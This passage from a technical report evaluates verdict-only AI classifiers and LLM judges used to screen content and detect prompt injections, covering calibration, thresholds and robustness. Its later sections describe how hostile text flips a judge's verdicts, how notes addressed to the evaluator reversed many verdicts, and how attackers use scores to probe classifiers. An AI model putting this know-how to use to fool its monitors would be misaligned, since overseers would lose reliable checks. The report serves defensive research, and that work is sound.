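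The same-size control supports this. Kev-4B is a decision model built on a version of Qwen3.5-4B, so Subramanian could compare it with a free-form judge of the same size and family. Without reasoning, that judge scored 65.6% on JudgeBench, against 66.6% for Kev-4B. With up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, it scored 84.0%, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Judging with reasoning took a median of 117 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B. In 63% of cases the judge reached the token limit and answered from unfinished reasoning, so a higher limit might have improved its score further.

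Subramanian replaced the single question with a checklist of yes/no questions about each response, some of which Claude Haiku wrote for that specific request. On LLMBar, the checklist raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.1% without any reasoning. The reasoning judge scored 84.7%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over Kev-4B with the checklist. On JudgeBench, the checklist helped Kev-4B little. Breaking a judgment into parts can replace reasoning when each part is easy to check, but not when the judge has to solve a maths problem.

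Another option is to reason once and reuse the result. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer to each JudgeBench prompt, so the decision models only had to check whether a response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the two reasoning judges. When 16 responses shared one reference, this method cost $0.0051 per prompt with Jev, compared with $0.0827 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. On RewardBench 2, where many requests have no single right answer, most decision models did worse with a reference than with a checklist.

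In one of the smaller tests, which is closer to screening, models read a record of a web agent's actions and estimated the probability that it had succeeded. At a threshold of 0.5, Kev-4B had the highest F1 of the first models compared, 75.0%. But when Subramanian raised its threshold to match the 81.8% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B found only 29.3% of the successes, fewer than any of the free-form judges had found at their own settings. So a reasoning judge can beat a verdict-only classifier at a strict setting, at least if it is a much stronger model. Reasoning improved GPT-5.6's own results only slightly, with an AUROC of 0.918 with reasoning and 0.907 without.

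These results apply to attack detection mainly through the distinction between verdicts that a model can recognise and verdicts that it has to work out. A model can probably recognise most attacks in public test sets without reasoning. It may have to work out whether an email telling an assistant to forward the sales figures is an attack, because that depends on who sent the email and what the user asked for. The accuracy figures don't apply to attack detection, because a judge that picks the better of two answers can't raise a false alarm and never has to find one attack among a thousand harmless messages.

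### Reasoning about some cases only

Subramanian also tested escalation, in which a decision model judged every item and sent those on which it had low confidence to Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Subramanian chose the confidence threshold on 30% of the items and tested it on the rest. On LLMBar, Perplexity's decision model, pplx-decider, escalated 17% of items and reached 91.7%, the same as Opus alone, at 21% of the cost. Jev escalated 10% and reached 90.7%.

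On JudgeBench, which was harder, pplx-decider sent 41% of items to Opus, and their combined accuracy was 91.5%, against 94.4% for Opus alone. Jev sent 60%, for a combined accuracy of 92.3%. Kev-4B is worse at detecting its own mistakes, and on LLMBar it had to escalate 80% of items to come within a point of Opus. On RewardBench 2, the threshold chosen for Jev escalated no items. Subramanian concludes that developers need a few hundred labelled items from their own data to set the threshold.

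This kind of escalation can't catch an attack that the first model confidently passes. Developers who worry more about missed attacks can set the first model to flag more inputs and use a second model to clear the false alarms.

Claude Code's auto mode uses reasoning only on actions that a first filter flags. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err towards blocking. On its own, the filter blocked 8.5% of 10,000 harmless actions and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Adding the reasoning stage lowered the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

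Reasoning thus removed about 95% of the filter's false alarms but also let through about 11% of the real dangerous actions the filter had caught. That looks like a good tradeoff, and it shows that a system with reasoning can work at a false-alarm rate well below 1%. But Anthropic does not report how many dangerous actions the filter alone would have caught with a stricter threshold, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reasoning. The 17% figure is also rough, since it is about nine actions.

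### When reasoning pays

Reasoning before the verdict usually lowers the detection rate when a classifier screens every text for familiar kinds of harmful content under a false-alarm limit of around 1%. Two research groups measured large drops, using different models. However, none of the tests that removed only the reasoning used prompt injections, and the models were much weaker than the best available now, so the drop may be a different size for a current model.

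Reasoning is more likely to help when the verdict takes several steps. The clearest cases are checking an answer against a source and applying a policy whose rules have exceptions, where Zhang and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most. Reasoning also makes sense for a second check of flagged texts, because the delay then affects few users and the judge is mainly there to clear false alarms.

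A developer should compare detection with and without reasoning at the false-alarm rate the product can tolerate. In the Apple study, the fine-tuned Llama was more accurate with reasoning, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught about a third as many harmful texts as it did without reasoning.

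## How predictable the verdicts and probabilities are

A developer who chooses a false-alarm limit from test results assumes that the classifier will behave the same way in use. Vendors advertise decision models as predictable, but the word covers several separate properties. Decision models very reliably give answers in a valid form, and they are fairly consistent when given the same text again. Their probabilities match how often texts really are unsafe well on some questions and poorly on others. No single threshold works for every task.

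### A valid answer

A model that can only choose among the options it receives cannot return an invalid answer. Rafe and Das (2026) make this point about Jev in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, where they used it to extract facts from 195,857 police crash reports. Requests can still fail, however. In the University of Bonn's evaluation of Jev, Deußer and colleagues sent 346,010 requests, and one failed because it was too long. One decision model that Subramanian tried returned server errors on 40% of calls.

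Free-form judges now come close to the same reliability if the developer asks for a short structured reply. In Subramanian's study, the share of calls that failed or gave an unusable reply was 0.74% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.32% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 0.14% for Claude Opus 5.5 and zero for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Those judges wrote only a verdict and a probability, so judges that also write out their reasons may fail more often. At Haiku's rate, a service that screens a million messages would get no usable verdict for 7,400 of them.

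The application's handling of those messages can matter more than their number. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) compared seven open decision models with general models. Some reasoning judges used up their token limit before reaching a verdict, and attacks then got through. A developer can block a text when no verdict arrives, as Mozilla.ai's toolkit does for SusFactor, but that turns every failure on a harmless text into a false alarm.

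### The same answer to the same text

Subramanian sent 50 requests twice to each of five hosted decision models. Four of them, including Jev, chose the same answer every time, and d1-ultra did so 96% of the time. The probabilities were less stable. Jev's changed by 0.014 on average and by 0.07 at most, and only pplx-decider returned the same probabilities on every request. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for Jev on different questions, with 39% of the repeated answers identical and an average change of 0.012.

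Changes this small rarely alter a verdict, but they can when a score is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and a text scores about 0.50, the application may block the text once and accept it later.

Subramanian did not repeat the requests to the free-form judges, so that study can't show which type is steadier. Li and colleagues repeated some questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, and read its probabilities from a single token. These changed by only 0.005 on average, less than Jev's. The stability therefore seems to come from reading a probability directly and doesn't require a purpose-built decision model. A judge that writes out its reasoning usually picks each word partly at random, which adds variation. In Na's experiment, however, the majority verdict over several rounds of reasoning differed from the original on only 5% of texts.

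*TypedBench* asked models to set the priority of support tickets under a written rule, then reworded the rule without changing its meaning. Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across the wordings, and the accuracy of three open decision models from the Kev family varied by 12 to 18 points. A developer who tidies up the wording of a policy may therefore change the verdicts unintentionally.

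Verdicts can also depend on the order of the input. When Subramanian swapped the two responses being compared, the strongest decision models changed 8% to 13% of their verdicts on JudgeBench, and the small Kev-4B changed 39%. The two judges that reasoned before giving a verdict changed at most 2.6%. This is an advantage of reasoning, although a classifier that reads one message at a time has no pair of responses to swap.

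Some models' answers also depend on the other questions in the request. Li and colleagues asked Jev ten questions at once, and its answers varied no more than when they repeated the same question. But Delaunay found that asking some open models several questions together can change their answers without warning. A team that adds a question about spam to a request that already checks for injections should therefore rerun its tests.

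Vendors also replace their models, so an application that always calls the latest version can start giving different verdicts even if its developers changed nothing. Deußer and colleagues pinned all their requests to version 1.13.0 of Jev, and Subramanian tested version 1.14 a few weeks later.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how well probabilities match outcomes is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts the texts into groups by score and finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of texts that are really unsafe. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

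$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\bar{p}_b - u_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of texts in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of texts, $\bar{p}_b$ is the group's average score and $u_b$ is the share of its texts that are unsafe. A made-up test with 1,000 texts and three groups might look like this.

| Range of scores | Texts | Average score | Share unsafe | Gap | Gap × share of texts |
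|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ECE is an average over all texts, so it can be small even when the scores are far off in the range where the verdicts are decided. Here it is 0.05, but at a threshold of 0.5 this classifier would miss 150 of the 340 unsafe texts. Of those 150, 120 are in the middle group, where the scores are much too low.

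A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. If 0.1% of messages are attacks, a program that gives every message a score of 0.001 has an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish attacks from other messages.

Small tests inflate the ECE, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier will not exactly match the share it predicts in a group of eight texts. *TypedBench* accounts for this by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores and comparing its error with the real one. The real error was larger for almost every model and question, often several times larger.

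### How well calibrated the models are

Guard models had calibration problems well before decision models appeared. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. They were significantly miscalibrated on jailbreaks, where a developer most needs a reliable score. Their calibration also varied with the chatbot that had written the response they were checking.

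The same study found that two simple corrections helped. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant $T$, which the developer fits on labelled examples:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ changes a score of 0.9 to 0.75 and a score of 0.99 to 0.91. Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer runs the classifier on an input with no content, checks which verdict it favours, and adjusts its scores to remove that bias.

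Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and never moves other scores across it. If a classifier scores most attacks at 0.3, no temperature will raise them above a threshold of 0.5. To catch these attacks, the developer has to shift the scores or lower the threshold.

Several of the newer decision models can be well calibrated, depending on the task. When Subramanian had models pick the better of two responses, Jev had an ECE of 0.019, the lowest of any model, and DReX-Max, d1-ultra and d1 had between 0.024 and 0.031. The four free-form judges had between 0.038 and 0.087. The most accurate judge, Opus 5.5 with reasoning, was the worst calibrated of the four.

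But the other ten decision models in that study had ECEs from 0.038 to 0.132, so the design doesn't ensure good calibration. The judges also had to state their probability in words, which tends to produce a few round numbers. Rafe and Das reached a similar conclusion when they compared models with 2,416 human judgments of crash reports. One general model was well calibrated without recalibration, while Jev and another general model were not. Jev overstated how common most events were, and recalibrating it on the human labels cut its error by a factor of 3.3.

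The Bonn evaluation shows how much the results depend on the question. Deußer and colleagues wrote one set of instructions per dataset, fixed it before the test, and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 groups. The table includes the two general models whose output they read at a single token.

| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among several options | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
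| One yes/no question | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes/no questions about labels that are mostly rare | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev's lead over Qwen on choice questions comes mainly from a few very large multilingual datasets. When all 33 datasets with such questions have equal weight, Jev and Qwen are nearly equal, at 0.074 and 0.075, and Gemma is much worse, at 0.184.

The last row is the most relevant to content moderation, where a service may ask about hate, self-harm, violence and several other categories at once. On these questions, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, but "yes" was the right answer only 4.1% of the time. On single yes/no questions, its average probability for "yes" was too low, at 46.5% when "yes" was right 51.8% of the time.

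*TypedBench* also found that the direction of the error depends on the question. Jev was underconfident in the main tests but overconfident when identifying the intent behind a prompt sent to a guard model. A correction fitted on one question can therefore make calibration worse on another. Delaunay found that yes/no questions need a clear definition of each answer for the probabilities to be well calibrated.

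### Whether related answers fit together

Calibration compares a model's answers with what turned out to be true. Another check, which requires no labels, compares the answers with each other. If a model gives 0.7 to "this message is an attack", it should give 0.3 to "this message is not an attack", because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Li and colleagues tested whether models give consistent probabilities to a statement and its opposite. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would produce. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when Li and colleagues read the probabilities from its first token, and by 0.122 when it stated them in words. With the first-token method,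 Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its opposite in 196 of the 480 pairs.

Jev's error was concentrated on uncertain cases, averaging 0.142 when the first answer was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that answer was close to 0 or 1. So asking whether a text is safe instead of whether it is unsafe can change the verdict on a borderline text, but hardly matters for a clear attack.

Jev also leaned towards "yes" on statements about a single label. Its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. If a developer asks separately whether the harm in a message is mild, moderate or severe, the three probabilities may therefore not add up to 1. They always do if the developer asks a single question with three options.

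The probabilities may still be wrong. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, built a test in which the correct probability is known. Each item either states the chance that something is true, such as 11%, or gives counts from which the model can calculate it. Jev's yes/no answers were off by 0.082 on average. When the same question offered "True" and "False" as options, the answers were off by 0.236, mostly because Jev gave very high probabilities to events that were only slightly more likely than not.

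This seems to contradict the Bonn results, where choices were better calibrated than yes/no questions, but the tests measure different things. Deußer and colleagues checked only the probability of the option Jev preferred, mostly on questions with a clear answer, whereas Porcedda chose questions with no certain answer. Borderline messages are more like Porcedda's questions. In any case, a threshold chosen for one type of question shouldn't be used for another. Li and colleagues found that Jev's yes/no and choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average.

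### Doubt when information is missing

A classifier's input often lacks information needed to reach the right verdict. If the input contains only the body of the email request for the sales figures, it doesn't show who sent the email, and the classifier's probability should reflect that uncertainty.

*TypedBench* tested whether models become less confident when a deciding fact is missing. Its rule for ticket priority depends partly on the customer's tier, so deleting the tier from a ticket left two priority levels that fit equally well. Jev still gave its preferred level an average probability of 0.89. The open Kev models gave theirs between 0.28 and 0.51, which is much closer to what the evidence supported. Jev was underconfident on the complete tickets, so a developer who had looked only at those would not have expected it to be overconfident when the tier was missing.

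In other tests the model could decline to choose. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, with the description of that case's ruling removed. The model had to pick the right description from five candidates or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right description with one from another case. Jev wrongly picked a description in 30.1% of these items, three other decision models in 41% to 61%, and six general models in 38% to 86%.

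Jev looks like the most careful model here in large part because it tends to answer "none" whether or not the right description is present. It answered "none" in 26.2% of the items where the right description was present, while each of the general models did so in fewer than 8%. Demir measured how well the probability of "none" separated items with the right description from items without it. Jev's AUROC was 0.784, compared with 0.887 for pplx-decider. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the general models, did slightly better than pplx-decider when both made the same number of unnecessary refusals.

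These results suggest giving a safe/unsafe classifier a third answer, such as "not enough information", and sending the texts that receive it to a person or a slower model. Neither study tested this on attacks. The *TypedBench* result also suggests that developers shouldn't count on the score being near 0.5 when information is missing.

### One threshold for every task

In the Bonn prompt-injection test, as noted earlier, Jev caught only half of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5, despite an AUROC of 0.982. The set contains 60 attacks and 56 harmless texts, which makes 3,360 pairs, so about 60 pairs were in the wrong order. Since Jev missed 30 attacks, only about two of the 56 harmless texts, on average, scored higher than a missed attack. The threshold for this task should therefore be below 0.5. (Deußer and colleagues did not look for the best value.)

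For jailbreaks, the threshold should be above 0.5. On ToxicChat, the set of real messages to a chatbot, Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 separate messages to find the threshold with the highest F1. That threshold, 0.85, raised F1 on the test messages from 0.717 to 0.833. The AUROC was 0.994, so the ranking was again very good.

A best F1 threshold of 0.85 is a sign of overconfidence. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of jailbreaks. Flagging one more text with a probability $p$ of being a jailbreak adds $2p$ to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated scores is never above 0.5. If the best threshold was 0.85, the texts that scored just below it were probably jailbreaks less than about 42% of the time,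 which is half the F1 at that threshold.

A developer who used the jailbreak threshold for injections would catch at most half of them, and one who used a low injection threshold for jailbreaks would get many more false alarms. Part of the difference may come from the test sets, since more than half of the injection set is attacks, while jailbreaks are rare in ToxicChat. Jev has no information about how common attacks are in the traffic it classifies.

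The two general models had similar problems.

| Test | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections: accuracy at 0.5 | 74.1% | 76.7% | 66.4% |
| Injections: ECE | 0.236 | 0.248 | 0.322 |
| Jailbreaks: F1 at 0.5 → at the tuned threshold | 0.717 → 0.833 | 0.743 → 0.726 | 0.542 → 0.680 |
| Toxic messages: F1 at 0.5 → at the tuned threshold | 0.786 → 0.793 | 0.779 → 0.793 | 0.703 → 0.735 |

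Tuning the threshold made Qwen slightly worse on jailbreaks, perhaps because 1,000 ordinary messages contain too few jailbreaks to set a threshold reliably. Tuning barely changed Jev's result on toxic messages from the same dataset and the same requests. So two questions about the same message can need different thresholds.

Jev's accuracy also varies by language. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, it answered 97.2% of the questions correctly in English and 91.1% in the median variety, but fewer than 70% in ten varieties, including 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 90.5% in English and between 33.8% and 70.3% in 16 African languages. Its ECE on that test was 0.165, about six times its overall figure for choices. Deußer and colleagues found that calibration was generally worst where accuracy was lowest, and that the calibration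 error on choices was almost always overconfidence. They didn't test attack detection by language, but a threshold chosen on English messages needs checking before a service uses it on messages in other languages.

### Setting the threshold from costs

If the probabilities are right, a developer can calculate the threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$ and a missed attack costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, and a text has probability $p$ of being an attack. Flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ on average, because the flag is wrong with probability $1-p$. Passing it costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

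$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If they are equally bad, it should be 0.5, so a developer who keeps the default of 0.5 is treating a missed attack as no worse than a wrongly blocked customer.

The rule also makes the threshold depend on the system's permissions. When those permissions limit the damage a missed attack can do, the threshold can be higher, and the classifier will raise fewer false alarms.

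But the rule requires the true probability, and the classifier outputs only a score. The following table assumes a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss.

| True probability | Classifier's score | What the rule does at 0.1 | Average cost of flagging | Average cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | Flags | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| 0.15 | 0.07 | Passes | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | Flags | 0.96 | 0.36 |

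In the first row the score is right and the rule picks the action with the lower loss. In the other two rows the rule picks the action with the higher loss, in one because the score is too low and in the other because it is too high.

This happened in practice when *TypedBench* used Jev's probabilities to set ticket priorities. With unequal costs, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost could turn out more expensive than simply taking Jev's top answer. Porcedda gives a worked example in which a wrong decision, such as marking a good email as spam, costs 100 and referring the case to a person costs 45. Jev gives the statement a probability of 0.632, so acting on it has an expected cost of 36.8 and looks like the best option. Porcedda's correction lowers the probability to 0.400, and then the best option is to act as if the statement were false. (Porcedda fitted the correction on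 the same questions used to evaluate it, so it may work less well elsewhere.)

The threshold also has to change when a classifier moves from test sets to real traffic, where attacks are rarer. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half attacks, but only one real message in 1,000 is an attack. The rule still requires a true probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Because the ratio of attacks to harmless texts is 999 times lower in real traffic, the classifier's score must imply odds of 999/9 = 111 to 1. The threshold on its scores should therefore be about 0.991 instead of 0.1.

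Rounding is a problem at extreme thresholds. Jev returns probabilities with two decimals, and in tests by Li and colleagues its probabilities for yes/no answers never went below 0.01 or above 0.99. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.001, and every message will score above it. Rafe and Das show that rounding also sets a minimum calibration error for rare events, which better ranking cannot remove.

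A developer who doesn't trust the probabilities can skip them and compare the total cost of different thresholds on labelled examples. With a share $\pi$ of attacks, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the average cost per message is

$$\pi\,(1-d)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,f\,C_{\text{false}}$$

This depends only on error rates, so it works for badly calibrated scores as long as the ranking is good. The developer still has to estimate the share of attacks. Suppose 0.1% of messages are attacks and a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the invented classifier from the start, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, would result in about 0.0104 units per message, compared with 0.009 with no classifier. Blocking every flagged message would therefore be worse than blocking nothing unless a miss did at least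 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Escalation changes that calculation, because a review usually carries a smaller loss than wrongly blocking someone. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.2 on the same scale and the reviewer is always right. Passing a text has the lowest expected loss when $9p$ is less than 0.2, so when the probability is below about 0.02. Blocking has the lowest expected loss when $1-p$ is less than 0.2, so when the probability is above 0.8. Everything in between should go to the reviewer. The lower limit determines how many attacks get through, and a calibration error of a few hundredths can move a text across it.

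## Whether a fixed set of answers protects the classifier from the text it reads

An attacker can add words to a text solely to change its score, so the classifier can itself be a target of prompt injection. Choosing a threshold by weighing the harms of different errors works only if the score reflects how dangerous the text is, and these added words can break that link. Limiting the classifier to a fixed set of answers prevents only some of the damage.

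### Hijacked behavior and flipped verdicts

Suppose a company has a model check each incoming email before its AI assistant reads it. A hostile email could make the checking model do something other than judge the email, such as write a misleading report for the assistant, reveal its own instructions or call a tool. The email could also leave the model doing its job but make it answer "safe" when the right answer is "unsafe".

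A verdict-only classifier handles the email in four steps:

1. The application sends the email with a question and a list of permitted answers. It gives the classifier no tools, so the email can't make it use one.
2. The classifier computes a probability for each permitted answer. It writes no text, so it can't produce a report or print its instructions.
3. Ordinary code checks the reply. Delaunay, for example, accepted a reply only if it gave a probability for every permitted answer and for nothing else, the probabilities added up to 1 within 0.001, and the reported choice was the most probable one.
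4. The application compares the probability with its threshold and passes or blocks the email.

These steps prevent hijacked behavior, but an attacker can still flip the verdict. The classifier computes a score $f(x)$ from the whole text $x$. The list of answers limits the values that $f$ can take, but not which parts of $x$ can change them. If the attacker adds a passage $n$, the classifier computes $f(x + n)$, which may fall on the other side of the threshold. The check in step 3 will accept a wrong "safe" because it is a valid reply.

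A general model has the same protection as a purpose-built decision model if the application gives it no tools and reads only its probabilities for the permitted answers. A judge that reasons before answering has most of this protection if the application discards the reasoning, although hostile text could still lead that reasoning to the wrong verdict.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to protect agents. A model without control over the agent's actions reads the untrusted text and can pass on only numbers, true/false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. The paper tests three agents with and without this restriction.

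| Agent | Attacks that succeeded: without → with restriction | Tasks completed: without → with restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% → 0.0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings by email | 63.0% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% → 0.0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, probably because bug reports explain problems in ordinary language, much of which doesn't fit into numbers and labels.

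The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. A hostile review could no longer order the agent to leave the page, but it might still have received a false score. The agent used the median of the scores, which limits the influence of any single review. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception. The attacks in their tests tried to give the agents commands, so the zeros in the table don't measure how often a hostile text could distort a score.

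Even with a fixed answer set, an attacker who changes the answer can do as much harm as the most dangerous option allows. Flipping a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict lets one bad text through or blocks one good one, but if the options are "archive", "reply" and "forward to accounts", the attacker chooses what the system does. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested this on Jev with 510 cases in which it chose an agent's next action and one option was the attacker's. Malicious content often shifted the probabilities but rarely changed the choice. Even attacks that used Jev's scores as feedback succeeded in only 3.5% of validation calls, compared with 1.8% before.

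### How much one answer can carry

Information theory gives an exact limit on what can pass through a fixed answer. An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits:

| Answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A probability with two decimals | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| A choice among 255 options | 255 | 8.0 bits |

Computers normally store a letter of English text in 8 bits, so a two-decimal probability has less room than a single letter.

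An answer reaches these limits only if all its values are equally likely. A classifier that flags 1% of texts conveys about 0.08 bits per verdict on average.

The limit applies to each answer separately, so a long list of answers can carry more. Ten two-decimal probabilities can hold about 67 bits, or eight letters. Jacob and colleagues therefore also capped the length of any list the restricted model could return. If a screening application asks three or four questions about each email, the answers are far too small to hold a useful instruction.

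### What to show outside users

An attacker also learns less from a safe-or-unsafe verdict than from a score. The verdict stays "unsafe" until a text gets through, while a score shows whether each change to the text brought it closer to the threshold.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derived a lower bound on the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each reply reveals at most $I$ bits about what the attacker wants to know, and the attacker accepts a chance $\varepsilon$ of failing, the number of attempts is at least

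$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

For a 1% chance of failing, the numerator is 6.6 bits. The attacker then needs at least 664 attempts if each reply reveals 0.01 bits, and at least 66 if it reveals 0.1 bits.

In experiments on seven language models, attacks took about 1,000 attempts when the attacker saw only the model's answer, about 100 when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the full reasoning. Seeing probabilities did not help attackers who worked through a prepared list, because they did not use the model's replies.

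The models in these experiments were chatbots, so the exact numbers don't apply to classifiers. Wu and Lim's result for Jev suggests that hiding scores helps less, at least when a model already resists most attacks. But hiding them has little downside, because the application can still use the score for its threshold, logs and escalation while returning only the verdict to the user. It should usually keep a reasoning judge's explanation internal as well. A company that has to justify a ban can name the rule the user broke without publishing the judge's full reasoning.

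Hiding scores doesn't help when the classifier is available to download, because an attacker can then run a private copy and read every score.

### A note addressed to the evaluator

Subramanian compared how easily different models' verdicts flip on the same task of picking the better of two responses. In 150 items from JudgeBench and 150 from LLMBar, Subramanian added a short note, addressed to the evaluator, to the wrong response. Subramanian instructed every model to treat the responses as data and ignore any claims in them about grading. Each model's results count only the items it judged correctly without the note.

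| Models | Correct verdicts that the note reversed |
|---|---|
| Five decision models: DReX-Max, d1-ultra, Microsoft Decision-1, d1 and pplx-decider | 0.0–4.7% |
| The other nine decision models, including Jev (23.3%) | 16.7–49.0% |
| Large free-form judges: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning | 0.4–2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model | 77.3% |

The output format can't explain these differences, because all 14 decision models returned the same kinds of answer, yet the note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and almost half of Mercury-Decide's. The free-form judges also had to return only a verdict and a probability, so the test doesn't compare a verdict with a written explanation. Reasoning doesn't explain much either, since GPT-5.6 scored 1.1% with it and 2.3% without it.

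Larger models seem to have lower rates, but not consistently. Perplexity's model had a rate of 4.7% at 27 billion parameters and 16.7% at 4.5 billion. Cloudflare's Clef had a rate of 17.7% at 27 billion parameters and 40.4% at 9 billion. In the Kev family, however, the rate rose slightly, from 32% at 4 billion parameters to 36% at 9 billion. DReX-Max, which also has 27 billion parameters, had a rate of 0.0%, compared with 17.7% for the Clef model of that size.

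Training is therefore the most likely cause of much of the variation. Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B are the same size and come from the same family, but the note reversed 32.2% of Kev's correct verdicts and 77.3% of Qwen's, possibly because Qwen's developers trained it to follow instructions in a conversation, while Kev's developers trained it to answer questions about a text. Subramanian didn't isolate the effect of training, and several developers don't publish how they trained their models.

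Some models seem to have given a lower rating to the response that contained the note to the evaluator. Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present. A safe/unsafe classifier might react the same way if its task is to detect injections, because such a note is evidence of an attack. The note would be weaker evidence for a classifier that detects hate speech.

These percentages aren't rates for safe/unsafe classifiers, since picking the better answer is a different task. Subramanian wrote the notes for this study and didn't adapt them to each model, so a determined attacker could do better. DReX-Max's zero comes from only about 260 items, so the true rate could be about 1%. Resistance to one added text doesn't guarantee resistance to another, because a different text reversed 5.1% of DReX-Max's verdicts.

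In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks, including content filtering, spam detection and choosing tools. They added four different texts, one at a time, to the material that six decision models had to judge. For Jev, 46.3% of correct answers flipped under at least one of the four texts, and this share ranged from 16.5% to 67.2% across the six models. Each text alone flipped between 15% and 32% of Jev's answers, which is consistent with Subramanian's 23.3%. Wu and Lim's 1.8% is far lower, but they counted only cases where Jev chose one particular action the attacker wanted. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when Jev had been close to undecided or the attacker controlled more of the text.

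Lan and colleagues then tried a selection of their attacks on 24 further models, and all 24 made errors. They had chosen attacks that fooled several models, so the error rates are higher than a random selection would give. The test also showed that a model can resist one kind of attack but not another. GLiNER2.5-Decide, with 340 million parameters, had the lowest error rate (11.4%) on small edits that kept a text's meaning, but it gave the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time when the attack added instructions.

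### Protecting the classifier's own input

A common precaution is to keep untrusted text in a marked field, apart from the developer's question, as Jev's request format does with its separate "state". Current decision models don't reliably treat everything in that field as material to judge, though a model could in principle learn to. Subramanian used named fields and an explicit warning, and the note still reversed up to 49% of verdicts. Lan and colleagues found that for four of six models, including Jev, hostile text did more damage in the data field than in the instructions.

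Neither study ran the same attacks without the marking, so it may still help somewhat. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, cites a benchmark of 12 models in which the choice of prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Developers should therefore test several layouts with hostile text in place. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) proposes defending decision models by using the provenance of each piece of text, meaning where it came from.

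The evidence is better for asking several narrow questions. Subramanian used a checklist of about ten yes/no questions per response and averaged the answers. If a note changes only one answer in ten, the average moves a tenth as far as that answer does. The checklist lowered the share of reversed verdicts for eight of the nine vulnerable models.

| Model | One question | Checklist |
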